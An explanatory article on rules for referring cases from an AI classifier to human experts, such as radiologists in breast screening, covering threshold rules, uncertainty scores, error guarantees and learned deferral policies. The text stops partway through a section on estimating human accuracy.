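# Uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral policies for referring cases from AI to human experts

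## What a referral rule decides and how it is judged

In referral, also called deferral, an AI model decides some cases alone and hands the others to a human expert, whose decision then counts. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes two examples. Online platforms let an algorithm filter out content that clearly breaks their rules and leave the rest to human moderators. Hospitals could use a model to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read only the images that need them. Both settings need a rule for dividing the cases, and such rules have their own research literature.

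Referral is one of several ways to have a human and a model work together. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from AI assistance, where the human sees the model's output before deciding, and from combination, where a formula merges the two answers. Assistance and combination need a human on every case, whereas referral needs one only on the referred cases, which is why understaffed services are interested in it. Mistakes in the referral rule matter because the human never gets the chance to correct them on the cases left to the model.

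### One mammogram

In breast screening, a model can read a woman's images and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to show cancer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used records from the German national screening programme to simulate referring some cases from a model to a radiologist. Their rule has two cut-offs. The model reports the mammogram as normal if the score is below the lower cut-off and as suspicious if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between the two, a radiologist reads the images without seeing the model's result. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the radiologist would decide a case that scored 0.3.

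In Mozannar and Sontag's notation, x is the case (the images), Y is the true answer (cancer or no cancer), h(x) is the model's answer and M is the radiologist's answer. The referral rule, r(x), equals 0 when the case stays with the model and 1 when it goes to the radiologist. M is not written as a function of x because the radiologist may know things that are not in x, such as what an earlier mammogram looked like.

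Y and M can differ even when both come from radiologists. In the chest X-ray example in *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), Y might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while M is the reading of a single radiologist outside that panel.

The whole arrangement errs when the model is wrong on a case it kept or the radiologist is wrong on a case that the rule referred:

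system error = P(h(x) ≠ Y and r(x) = 0) + P(M ≠ Y and r(x) = 1)

The name "system error" comes from Mozannar and colleagues. The formula counts every mistake equally, which would not suit a screening programme, because a missed cancer and a needless follow-up appointment do very different harm. Mozannar and Sontag give a more general version that sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake and can add one for using the expert's time.

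Two more quantities describe how the rule divides the work. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone, and the referral rate is one minus coverage. (NHS statistics use "coverage" for the share of women screened within the past three years, which has nothing to do with this.)

### What screening programmes count

Accuracy alone is a poor measure when disease is rare. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) gives a rate of 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024/25. A model that labelled every mammogram normal would be right 99.1% of the time but would find no cancers. Screening studies therefore split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reading flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

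A flagged woman faces recall, meaning the service calls her back for further tests. (In machine-learning papers, "recall" means sensitivity.) The NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024) warns that high recall rates cause unnecessary anxiety and burden assessment clinics, and it tells services to track the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

In the United Kingdom and many other countries, two people read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where further readers decide whether to recall the woman. Local practice varies. Of the five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), three arbitrated only disagreements and two arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

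Arbitration changes sensitivity and specificity considerably. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed 45,602 women through double reading by humans. When a recall by either reader counted, sensitivity was 55.7% and specificity 91.3%. After arbitration, they were 48.0% and 96.5%. "The human answer" M in a screening study may therefore be one reader's opinion or the result of the whole process, and a referral rule can compare well with a single reader but poorly with the whole process. Leibig and colleagues, for instance, compared their pathway with the individual radiologist before the consensus conference, the German counterpart of arbitration.

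The definition of Y needs the same care. Warren and colleagues' sensitivity of near 50% is less alarming than it sounds because they followed the women for 39 months and counted as missed any cancer that surfaced before or at the next screening round, including many that no reader had spotted at the time. Kelly and colleagues show how much the definition alone can change a result. On the same mammograms, the same AI system had a sensitivity of 54.1% with 39 months of follow-up and 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had detected.

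### Where uncertainty scores come from

Many referral rules act on a number that measures how unsure the model is. The cheapest one uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared referral methods for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina. One of their scores takes the model's probability s of disease and computes 1 − 2·|s − 0.5|, which is 0 when the model is sure either way and 1 when s is exactly 0.5. With more than two possible answers, the usual equivalent is the highest class probability, where a low value means an unsure model. Entropy is another choice. For two classes it is

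H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and it also peaks at 0.5, so with two classes it ranks cases in the same order as the highest probability does. With three or more classes the two can disagree.

Other scores need several answers for the same image. An ensemble gets them from a handful of networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) runs a single network repeatedly, switching off a random selection of its units each time. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and draws a new set of weights for every run. Wundram and Baumgartner took ten answers per image from each of these methods and used their variance as the uncertainty score.

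These scores do not all measure the same thing. Suppose ten networks each return 0.5 on one mammogram, while on another, five return 0.01 and five return 0.99. The average is 0.5 both times, so the entropy of the average is also the same, at its maximum of 1 bit. But the uncertainty has different sources, and *JUCAL* (2026) uses much the same contrast to explain them. When all the networks return 0.5, the uncertainty seems to come from the ambiguous image itself, and papers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If confident networks contradict each other, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the model's limited data, and more training examples might remove it.

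*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumour classification, separates the two by subtraction. It treats the entropy of the averaged prediction as total uncertainty and subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs, which it treats as the part due to ambiguity. The remainder, known as mutual information, is the disagreement between runs. For the mammogram on which all ten networks output 0.5, the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the one on which they disagree, each network's entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

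Variance across runs behaves much like mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) found that mutual information and the standard deviation across runs put test samples in nearly the same order, both for ensembles and for Bayesian networks. A rule based on entropy would refer both mammograms, while a rule based on variance would refer only the one on which the networks disagree, even though the model gives roughly even odds on the other.

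Whether that is foolish depends on the radiologist. If the network has seen only a few images of that kind, a radiologist who has seen hundreds may find the case easy. If the image is truly ambiguous, the radiologist may be guessing too. Experts often disagree about ambiguous cases. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in which agreement between observers reached only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

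In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty do not separate as cleanly as they do in the arithmetic. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) points out that poor image quality makes a scan both more ambiguous and unlike the training data, which can cause the members of an ensemble to disagree. A high disagreement score may then reflect the ambiguity, the unfamiliarity, or both.

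People also need to be able to rely on a score's scale, which requires calibration, or agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Under the usual definition, a calibrated model that is 95% confident on each of a large set of mammograms gets about 95% of them right. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. In the weakest sense that Nalisnick and colleagues define, a model only has to match the overall frequency. A model that gave every woman a cancer probability of 0.009 would pass if 0.9% of the women had cancer, but no rule could use its scores to choose which women to refer.

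According to *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, calibration gives a cut-off a stable meaning in the population where the model is used. If a model overstates its confidence but still ranks the cases correctly, a rule that refers the least certain 20% picks the same cases as it would with a calibrated model, but a rule that leaves the model to decide every case above 95% confidence lets through more errors than its designers intended.

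### Two yardsticks

One way to judge a referral rule is to measure how often the model is right on the cases it keeps. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calls this selective accuracy. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) scores models this way, measuring performance on the retained images at every possible referral rate. Wundram and Baumgartner do the same, using balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) because only about 3% of their images show glaucoma. Selective accuracy is easy to compute because it needs no human answers. Hospitals also need to know how often the model errs when it decides alone, and selective accuracy measures this.

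The other yardstick is the accuracy of the whole system, which is one minus system error. The link between the two is simple:

system error = coverage × (model's error rate on kept cases) + referral rate × (human's error rate on referred cases)

Selective accuracy depends on only one term in this formula, the model's error rate on kept cases. It therefore treats a referred case as solved, even if the expert gets it wrong.

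A hypothetical reading test of 1,000 mammograms contains three kinds of images. Some show a faint shadow in dense tissue, which is hard for both the radiologist and the model to interpret. Others contain a small change that is noticeable only in comparison with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the radiologist has and the model lacks. The rest are clear.

| Kind of image | Cases | Model would get wrong | Radiologist would get wrong |
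|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 200 | 60 | 80 |
| Change since earlier mammogram | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Clear | 600 | 0 | 12 |

Working alone, the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 90%. A rule then refers the 200 cases with faint shadows, where the model errs most often. The model gets 40 of the remaining 800 cases wrong, so its selective accuracy rises to 95%. But the radiologist gets 80 of the referred cases wrong, so the hospital pays for 200 extra readings while total errors rise to 120 and the system's accuracy falls to 88%.

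If the rule instead refers the images that show a change since the earlier mammogram, selective accuracy drops to 92.5%, because the model keeps the faint shadows, on which it makes 60 errors. The radiologist adds only 10 errors, so the system as a whole reaches 93% accuracy. That is better than the model alone or the radiologist alone, who would make 102 errors on the full set. Researchers call this complementarity, meaning that the human and the model err on different cases, so a good division of the work does better than either. A comparison based on selective accuracy would still favor the rule that refers the faint shadows.

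Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) describe the same point in terms of cause and effect in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. The effect of referring a case is the human's correctness minus the model's: +1 if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. These effects sum to −20 over the faint shadows and +30 over the images with a change. Dividing each sum by the 1,000 cases and adding the result to the model's 90% gives the 88% and the 93%.

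This measure requires records of both the human's answers and the correct answers on the referred cases. Old records may not reliably show how accurate people will be on those cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people's accuracy on deferred cases changes with what the system tells them about the deferral.

Leibig and colleagues report both measures, and in their study the two agree. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.982 on the mammograms it kept, against 0.951 when it had to score every mammogram. (The area is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case.) Any rule that keeps the cases with the highest and lowest scores and refers the rest should produce some gain of this kind. The results for the whole system are more informative.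 Its sensitivity was 89.8% and its specificity 94.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist alone. The system's figures include radiologists' actual decisions on the women whose scores fell in the middle band.

The main approaches to building r(x) differ in how much of this information they use. A threshold rule refers a case when a score computed from the model alone passes a fixed cut-off or falls between two cut-offs. Learned deferral trains a referral policy, often together with the model, on cases where both Y and M are recorded. Post-hoc deferral leaves a finished model unchanged and trains only a referral rule that uses the model's score.

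## The case for a threshold on model uncertainty

People who favor a threshold rule argue that a model should hand over the cases on which it is most likely to be wrong, and that its own probabilities are enough to find them. The rule does not depend on how well the human would do on those cases. The main theoretical support comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who published the rule in 1957 while at the Burroughs Corporation and extended the analysis at IBM in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. Chow was working on machines that read printed characters on checks and other business documents. Such a machine could reject a smudged character instead of guessing, and staff would rescan it or inspect it by hand.

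### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and handing a case to a human costs c, whatever the case. For each case x, the model has a probability for every possible answer. If it keeps the case, it should choose the most probable answer. Call that answer's probability p_max(x). The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p_max(x), and since an error costs 1, this is also the expected cost of keeping the case. Referral is cheaper when

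1 − p_max(x) > c, or equivalently p_max(x) < 1 − c

Chow's rule is to choose the option with the lower loss in each case. This gives the lowest total loss because the decision on one case does not change the loss on any other.

With c = 0.1, the model refers every mammogram on which its more probable answer has a probability below 0.9. These are the mammograms with a cancer probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the same band as in the earlier screening example. If c is 0.5 or more, the rule never refers a two-answer case, because the more probable answer has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong.

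The rule also limits the model's error rate on the cases it keeps to at most c, because each of those cases has an error probability of at most c. The benefit of each further referral shrinks as the cut-off gets stricter. Preventing one expected model error takes about two referrals among cases where p_max is close to 0.5, but twenty where it is 0.95. Chow's 1970 paper shows how to use this relationship to calculate error rates without checking any answers. If lowering c from 0.10 to 0.09 sends another 2% of cases to humans, each of those cases has an error probability between 0.09 and 0.10, so the model's errors fall by 0.18% to 0.20% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any cut-off, provided that the probabilities are right.

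Many services cannot estimate c but know how many cases their staff can read. Suppose radiologists have time for 200 of every 1,000 mammograms. If a rule refers a case with an error probability of 0.1 and keeps one with 0.3, swapping the two lowers the model's expected errors by 0.2 for the same workload. The model's expected errors are therefore lowest when the radiologists read the 200 cases with the lowest p_max. If the highest p_max among those 200 is about 0.93, the service has in effect applied Chow's rule with c = 0.07.

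In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study small models that pass difficult cases to larger ones. They note that under mild conditions every limit on the referral rate corresponds to some referral cost. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) add a third formulation, which is to keep as many cases as possible while holding the error rate on them below a target. They prove that a fixed cost, a limit on referrals and a target error rate all lead to a threshold on the model's expected loss. The result holds for any trained classifier, including a mediocre one. The only complication arises when many cases sit exactly on the cut-off, because the optimal rule may then have to refer a random selection of them to hit the target.

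### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A screening programme would treat some errors as worse than others. Suppose it assigns a loss of 50 to a missed cancer, 1 to a false recall and 0.5 to a referral. If p is the probability of cancer, reporting the mammogram as normal has an expected loss of 50p, and reporting it as suspicious has an expected loss of 1 − p. Reporting it as normal is better than referral when 50p < 0.5, which means p is below 0.01. Reporting it as suspicious is better than referral when 1 − p < 0.5, which means p is above 0.5. The model should therefore refer cases where p is between 0.01 and 0.5.

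| Cancer probability | Expected cost of "normal" | Expected cost of "suspicious" | Cheapest choice | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.995 | Normal | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Refer, at 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 0.70 | Refer, at 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 30.00 | 0.40 | Suspicious | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 47.50 | 0.05 | Suspicious | 0.29 |

Entropy is symmetric about a probability of 0.5, but the band from 0.01 to 0.5 is not, so entropy ranks these cases wrongly. The mammogram with a cancer probability of 0.02 has the most to gain from referral, because the model's best answer has an expected cost of 0.98, almost twice the cost of a radiologist's reading, yet entropy ranks it fourth out of five. An entropy cut-off low enough to refer it would also refer every mammogram with a cancer probability between 0.02 and 0.98, including many that the model should recall without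 referral. A cut-off on the highest class probability has the same problem.

The correct score is the expected loss of the model's best answer, which here is the smaller of 50p and 1 − p. It peaks at p = 1/51, about 0.02, where the two answers have the same expected loss. For other loss values, the lower cut-off is the ratio of the loss from a referral to the loss from a miss, and the upper cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a referral to the loss from a false recall.

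The cost of referring a case can be hard to express in the same units as the cost of missing a cancer. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class problems with unequal error costs, describes Pietraszek's alternative, which replaces the referral cost with a cap on the share of cases referred. The method still requires the costs of the two types of error and still produces two cut-offs.

### What the theorem assumes

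Chow's proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. In the screening example, the model has to be accurate at very low probabilities, because about 9 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, which puts the average woman's probability just under the lower cut-off of 0.01. If the model gives a probability of 0.008 to a group of women whose true probability is 0.016, it clears them at an expected cost of 0.8 each, when referral would have cost 0.5.

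*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. It favors choosing the two cut-offs from the model's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. Developers look for the pair with the lowest total cost on cases with known answers, and the paper cites comparisons on real data in which this worked better than Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* addresses the same problem. When the estimated probabilities contain errors, a single cut-off no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, so the paper proposes a separate cut-off for each class. This improved on Chow's rule on remote-sensing images. Both methods still compare a score from the model with fixed cut-offs, and they need correct answers for a sample of cases but no human readings.

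The proof also assumes that c is the same for every referral, but c can include human errors as well as human time. If a reading takes time worth 0.05 and radiologists get 4% of referred cases wrong, whichever cases are referred, then c is 0.09 and the rule works as before. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) also connects deferral to the classical problem of when a model should abstain, which its deferral objective reduces to when the term for the expert's errors is dropped. Even if human error varies from case to case, the threshold stays optimal as long as ranking cases by the model's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the human.

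### Getting the ranking right

When a quota sets the cut-off, only the order of the cases matters. Franc and colleagues call any score that ranks cases by their true expected loss a "proper uncertainty score". They also show how to learn such a score for a classifier that is already trained. One method trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss, using cases with known answers.

A model can rank cases correctly by disease probability but incorrectly by expected loss. With the screening costs above, a woman with a cancer probability of 0.02 has an expected loss of 0.98 and a woman with a probability of 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.70, so the first should go to a radiologist before the second. If a model halves every probability, it still ranks the two women correctly by risk, and its area under the ROC curve is unchanged. But their probabilities are now 0.01 and 0.15, which give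 expected losses of 0.50 and 0.85, so the second woman is placed ahead of the first. A good area under the curve therefore doesn't show that a model will refer the right cases, even under a quota.

A cut-off on the variance of repeated predictions, the score that Wundram and Baumgartner used, is a different rule from Chow's. For a yes-or-no question, suppose repeated runs give the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, with mean q̄. Expected loss depends only on q̄. The variance of the answer itself splits into two parts:

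q̄(1 − q̄) = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + variance of the qᵢ

When both kinds of error are equally serious, Chow's rule ranks cases in the same order as the left-hand side. The right-hand side separates ambiguity from disagreement between runs, much as the entropy subtraction did earlier. A variance rule uses only the disagreement.

Chow's rule and a variance rule can rank cases in opposite orders. Suppose ten networks all return 0.6 for one image, while for a second image five return 0.7 and five return 0.9. The variance is 0 for the first image and 0.01 for the second, so a variance rule would refer the second before the first. Chow's rule would do the reverse, because the mean probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, and if they are accurate, the model's answer is wrong 40% of the time on the first image and 20% on the second. The earlier argument for a variance rule was that radiologists may find unfamiliar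 images easy. That is a claim about human errors, which Chow's theorem does not cover.

### Guarantees for the cases the model keeps

Researchers have separately studied what accuracy can be guaranteed when a model may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for this and studied the risk-coverage trade-off, which is how the error rate on the cases a model answers changes with the share of cases it answers.

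In the noise-free setting, at least one classifier in the family under consideration is right about every case. A learner can then avoid all errors on the cases it answers by keeping every classifier that fits all the training examples and answering only when they all agree. The perfect classifier is among them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. However, coverage, the share of cases the learner answers, can be low when the training set is small.

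Mammogram data are noisy, because two images that look the same to a model can come from one woman with cancer and one without. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to noisy data. They proved that a model that abstains on some cases can match the best classifier in its family on the rest, and that the share of abstentions shrinks as the training set grows. This guarantee is of little use if the best classifier in the family is poor. The strategy also takes too much computation to carry out exactly, so they approximated it.

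Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a more practical method that works with an already trained network and any confidence score. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), also takes a sample of cases with known answers, a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It tries a cut-off, counts the errors among the sample cases that the model would keep, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate for kept cases. If the limit is below the target, the algorithm tries a looser cut-off; otherwise it tries a stricter one. It returns a final cut-off and an error limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

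This requires a manageable number of cases for common errors. For a single cut-off chosen in advance, about 300 kept cases with no errors are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. Searching for the cut-off requires more error-free cases. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search takes about ten steps, and the algorithm divides δ among them, so it would need about 530.

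This kind of guarantee is harder to establish for rare diseases. A cancer screening programme would want a separate limit on missed cancers, because clearing every woman would already give an error rate below 1%. To show in the same way that the model misses fewer than 1% of the cancers among the cases it doesn't refer, the programme would need about 300 such cancers with no misses. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, that requires records from more than 33,000 women. The guarantee also applies only to the population the sample came from.

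### When low confidence is a poor guide

Raising the confidence cut-off should make the model more accurate on the cases it keeps, but this depends on the confidence score. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that accuracy on the kept cases never falls as the cut-off rises if and only if the score has no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence values in which the model is more accurate than it is on all the cases above the band.

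The proof is short. Moving the cut-off from a up to b discards the cases with confidence between a and b. Before the move, accuracy was a weighted average of the accuracy in that band and the accuracy above it, so discarding the band lowers accuracy only if the band was more accurate than the cases above it. Doku describes the condition as straightforward and presents it mainly as a check to run before deployment, by sorting cases with known answers into confidence bands and looking for a band that is more accurate than those above it.

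Doku used 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to test whether a model's accuracy rises with its confidence. The model had to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Its accuracy rose across all five confidence bands, from 23.1% in the lowest to 93.9% in the highest. But the model was right on only 34.8% of stays overall. Although its confidence score passed the test, a cut-off of 0.8, which gave 93% accuracy, let the model handle only 3% of stays and left the rest to people.

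In a different experiment, on film ratings, the score failed on one test set. Doku used the number of past ratings behind each prediction as the confidence score and measured root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings. On a test set of new users, dropping the 25% of predictions with the least data reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012. On a test set of later ratings, dropping 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035.

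Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings shows where data are missing but not where tastes have changed. Disagreement among five models trained from different starting points did better on the later ratings. The models' error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise, as the 25% of predictions on which they disagreed most were removed. Film ratings are very different from mammograms, but the result suggests that the choice of score can matter more than the choice of cut-off.

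A convenient confidence score can perform badly, as a test on brain scans shows. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave 3,888 MRI slices to eight vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Of these, 1,206 slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and the rest from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model had to say whether the slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then tried every possible confidence cut-off and chose the best one after seeing the correct answers, which gave the threshold rule an unfair advantage.

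Even so, no cut-off for any model produced a set of slices from glioma patients with an error rate of 5% or less. With the error limit raised to 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. MedGemma-4B, which is tuned for medical use, had a mean stated confidence of 95% but missed more than half of the slices with lesions.

A model's stated confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave and little on whether that answer was right. For patients and volunteers combined, Gemma-4-12B's mean confidence was 96.9% when it correctly reported a tumor and 97.0% when it wrongly reported one. When it reported no tumor, the mean was 90.5% whether it was right or wrong. At a 20% error limit on the glioma patients, accepting all of its "tumor" answers regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of slices, against 48.3% for the best confidence cut-off. Recalibration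 would not help. Temperature scaling, a common method, rescales the confidence values without changing their order, so any cut-off on the new scale selects the same slices as some cut-off on the old one.

InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the healthy volunteers without referring any slices, because it rarely reported a tumor in their scans. On the patients, it missed 58% of the slices with lesions, a problem that testing on healthy people alone would have hidden.

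The study has two limitations. The correct answers came from outlines of tumor and treatment-related change drawn using several types of scan, so some marked areas may not have been visible on the slice given to the model. The researchers repeated the test on four of the models using only large lesions and normal slices far from any marked area, and again no cut-off met the 5% limit. The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

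Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that Chow's theorem does not use stated confidence as its score. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point to studies in which probabilities taken from inside such models worked better, and they attribute the weakness to the stated confidence of models without task-specific tuning. The theorem specifies what to do with a good estimate of expected loss, but a particular score has to be tested on the patients the model will serve to see whether it is a good estimate.

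### The practical case

Threshold rules are appealing largely because they do not require data on the human experts' judgments. A hospital may know from biopsies and follow-up which of its past patients had cancer, but it is unlikely to know what each of its current radiologists would have said about every image. It can still introduce a threshold rule before collecting any human readings, and it does not have to retrain anything when a radiologist leaves.

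The number of labelled cases needed depends on how the hospital sets the cut-off. For a quota, the hospital needs only a batch of recent scores to find the value that separates the least certain 20% of cases from the rest. A cut-off based on costs needs calibrated probabilities, and a guaranteed error rate needs a labelled sample of the kind SGR uses. In each case, the hospital should still check on labelled cases that the model is wrong more often when its score indicates more uncertainty.

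A hospital can also use the same model at every referral rate. If staff shortages force it to cut referrals from 20% to 10%, it only has to move the cut-off along the same ranked list. Jitkrittum and colleagues count this among the main attractions of confidence-based rules, since developers can adjust how often an existing model passes cases on. They also cite several studies in which such rules matched more complicated methods that change how the models are trained, although in those studies one model deferred to another. Soen and colleagues, who develop a learned alternative, also want referral methods to adapt to different rates without full retraining, which can be prohibitively expensive for large models. A threshold already does this, and it is easy to inspect because every referral depends only on a single score and its cut-offs.

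## The case for training a policy on human and model errors

Supporters of learned deferral argue that a referral helps only when the human does better on that case than the model would have, so a good rule has to estimate the accuracy of both. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach "learning to defer" and gave a medical example. Suppose a model for detecting melanoma is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment and reports high uncertainty on them. A threshold rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For an illness that the doctor knows very well, the model should refer more often than its uncertainty suggests.

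Madras and colleagues treated the doctor's behavior as fixed and trained the model, with an option to pass, to make the combined output accurate. The older objective behind threshold rules adds a constant penalty for each rejected case. Theirs changes only that term, replacing the constant with the human's loss on the case. The two objectives are equivalent if that loss is the same on every case. The researchers tested the idea on simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain.

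In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag derived the best possible deferral rule for this setting and a training objective that provably leads to it. Much of the later research builds on their formulation.

### Comparing the model with the human

Let p_max(x) again be the probability of the model's best answer. P(M = Y | x) is the probability that the human gets case x right, and c is now the cost of the human's time alone. If an error costs 1, keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − p_max(x), and referring it has an expected cost of 1 − P(M = Y | x) + c. Referral is therefore cheaper when

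P(M = Y | x) > p_max(x) + c

As with Chow's rule, making the cheaper choice on each case gives the lowest total cost.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the human is equally accurate on every case, so its fixed referral penalty can account for human errors. If human accuracy varies, a single cut-off on p_max may no longer give the best division of cases between the human and the model.

In the hypothetical test of 1,000 mammograms, the model is right on 70% of the faint shadows and the radiologist on 60%, so the model should keep them even if readings are free. On the images with a change since the earlier mammogram, the model is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 95%, so these are worth referring if a reading costs less than 0.15. A threshold rule would refer the faint shadows first.

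The comparison uses the human's accuracy given only the model's input, x. A radiologist may do better because of an earlier mammogram, but the rule can use that advantage only if something in the current images indicates which cases it applies to. Mozannar and Sontag describe finding such cases as the hard part of the task. If nothing in x predicts the human's errors, the estimate of human accuracy is the same for every case and the rule becomes an uncertainty threshold again. Jitkrittum and colleagues report the same limit for learned rules that pass cases from one model to another.

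### Why system error cannot be trained directly

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error. System error doesn't provide such a direction because it is a count of mistakes. The count jumps when a decision flips, but a tiny change to the network usually leaves every answer and referral, and therefore the count, unchanged.

Other search methods also have limits. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, in which the classifier and the referral rule each divide the cases with a straight boundary and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. They proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same. Without referral, a perfect straight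 boundary is easy to find if one exists. They also formulated an exact search as an integer program, but it is practical only for data sets of moderate size.

Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for system error.

### Adding a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag treat referral as one more answer that the network can give. A mammogram model that chooses between "normal" and "cancer" gets a third output, "defer". A softmax function converts the three scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

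loss = −log(output for the true answer) − [M = Y] × log(output for "defer")

The bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and it falls as the true answer's output rises. The second term falls as the "defer" output rises, but only on cases the human got right.

Suppose a woman has cancer and the network outputs 0.5 for "normal", 0.3 for "cancer" and 0.2 for "defer". If the radiologist missed the cancer, the second term of the loss is zero, which leaves −log 0.3, or about 1.20 with natural logarithms. The next training step raises the score for "cancer" and lowers the other two, so the network becomes less likely to refer similar images.

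If the radiologist found the cancer, the loss is −log 0.3 − log 0.2, or about 2.81. The training step now raises the scores for both "cancer" and "defer" and lowers the score for "normal". The lowest possible loss for this case alone is about 1.39, reached when "cancer" and "defer" are both 0.5.

Over many similar cases, these adjustments balance out. Write a for P(M = Y | x). On average, the loss gives each answer's term a weight equal to that answer's probability and gives the "defer" term a weight of a. The loss is lowest when the outputs are in proportion to their weights, which add up to 1 + a:

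output for answer y = P(Y = y | x) / (1 + a)

output for "defer" = a / (1 + a)

Both formulas have the same denominator, so "defer" is the largest output exactly when a is greater than p_max. If the system follows its largest output, it applies the optimal rule for free readings. For the hypothetical mammograms, with each row's rates taken as the true probabilities for every image of that kind, the ideal outputs are:

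| Kind of image | Model right | Radiologist right | Output for best answer | Output for "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 | Keep |
| Change since earlier mammogram | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Refer |
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Keep |

The method is easy to adopt because it only requires adding an output to an existing network and changing the loss function. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), which studies experts whose skill changes, still starts from this loss.

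### Estimating the human's accuracy

Developers can use the same formulas to calculate the network's estimate of human accuracy. If d is the "defer" output, that estimate is d / (1 − d). An output of 0.375 implies an accuracy of 60%, which is correct for the faint shadows, but an output of 0.6 implies an impossible accuracy of 150%.

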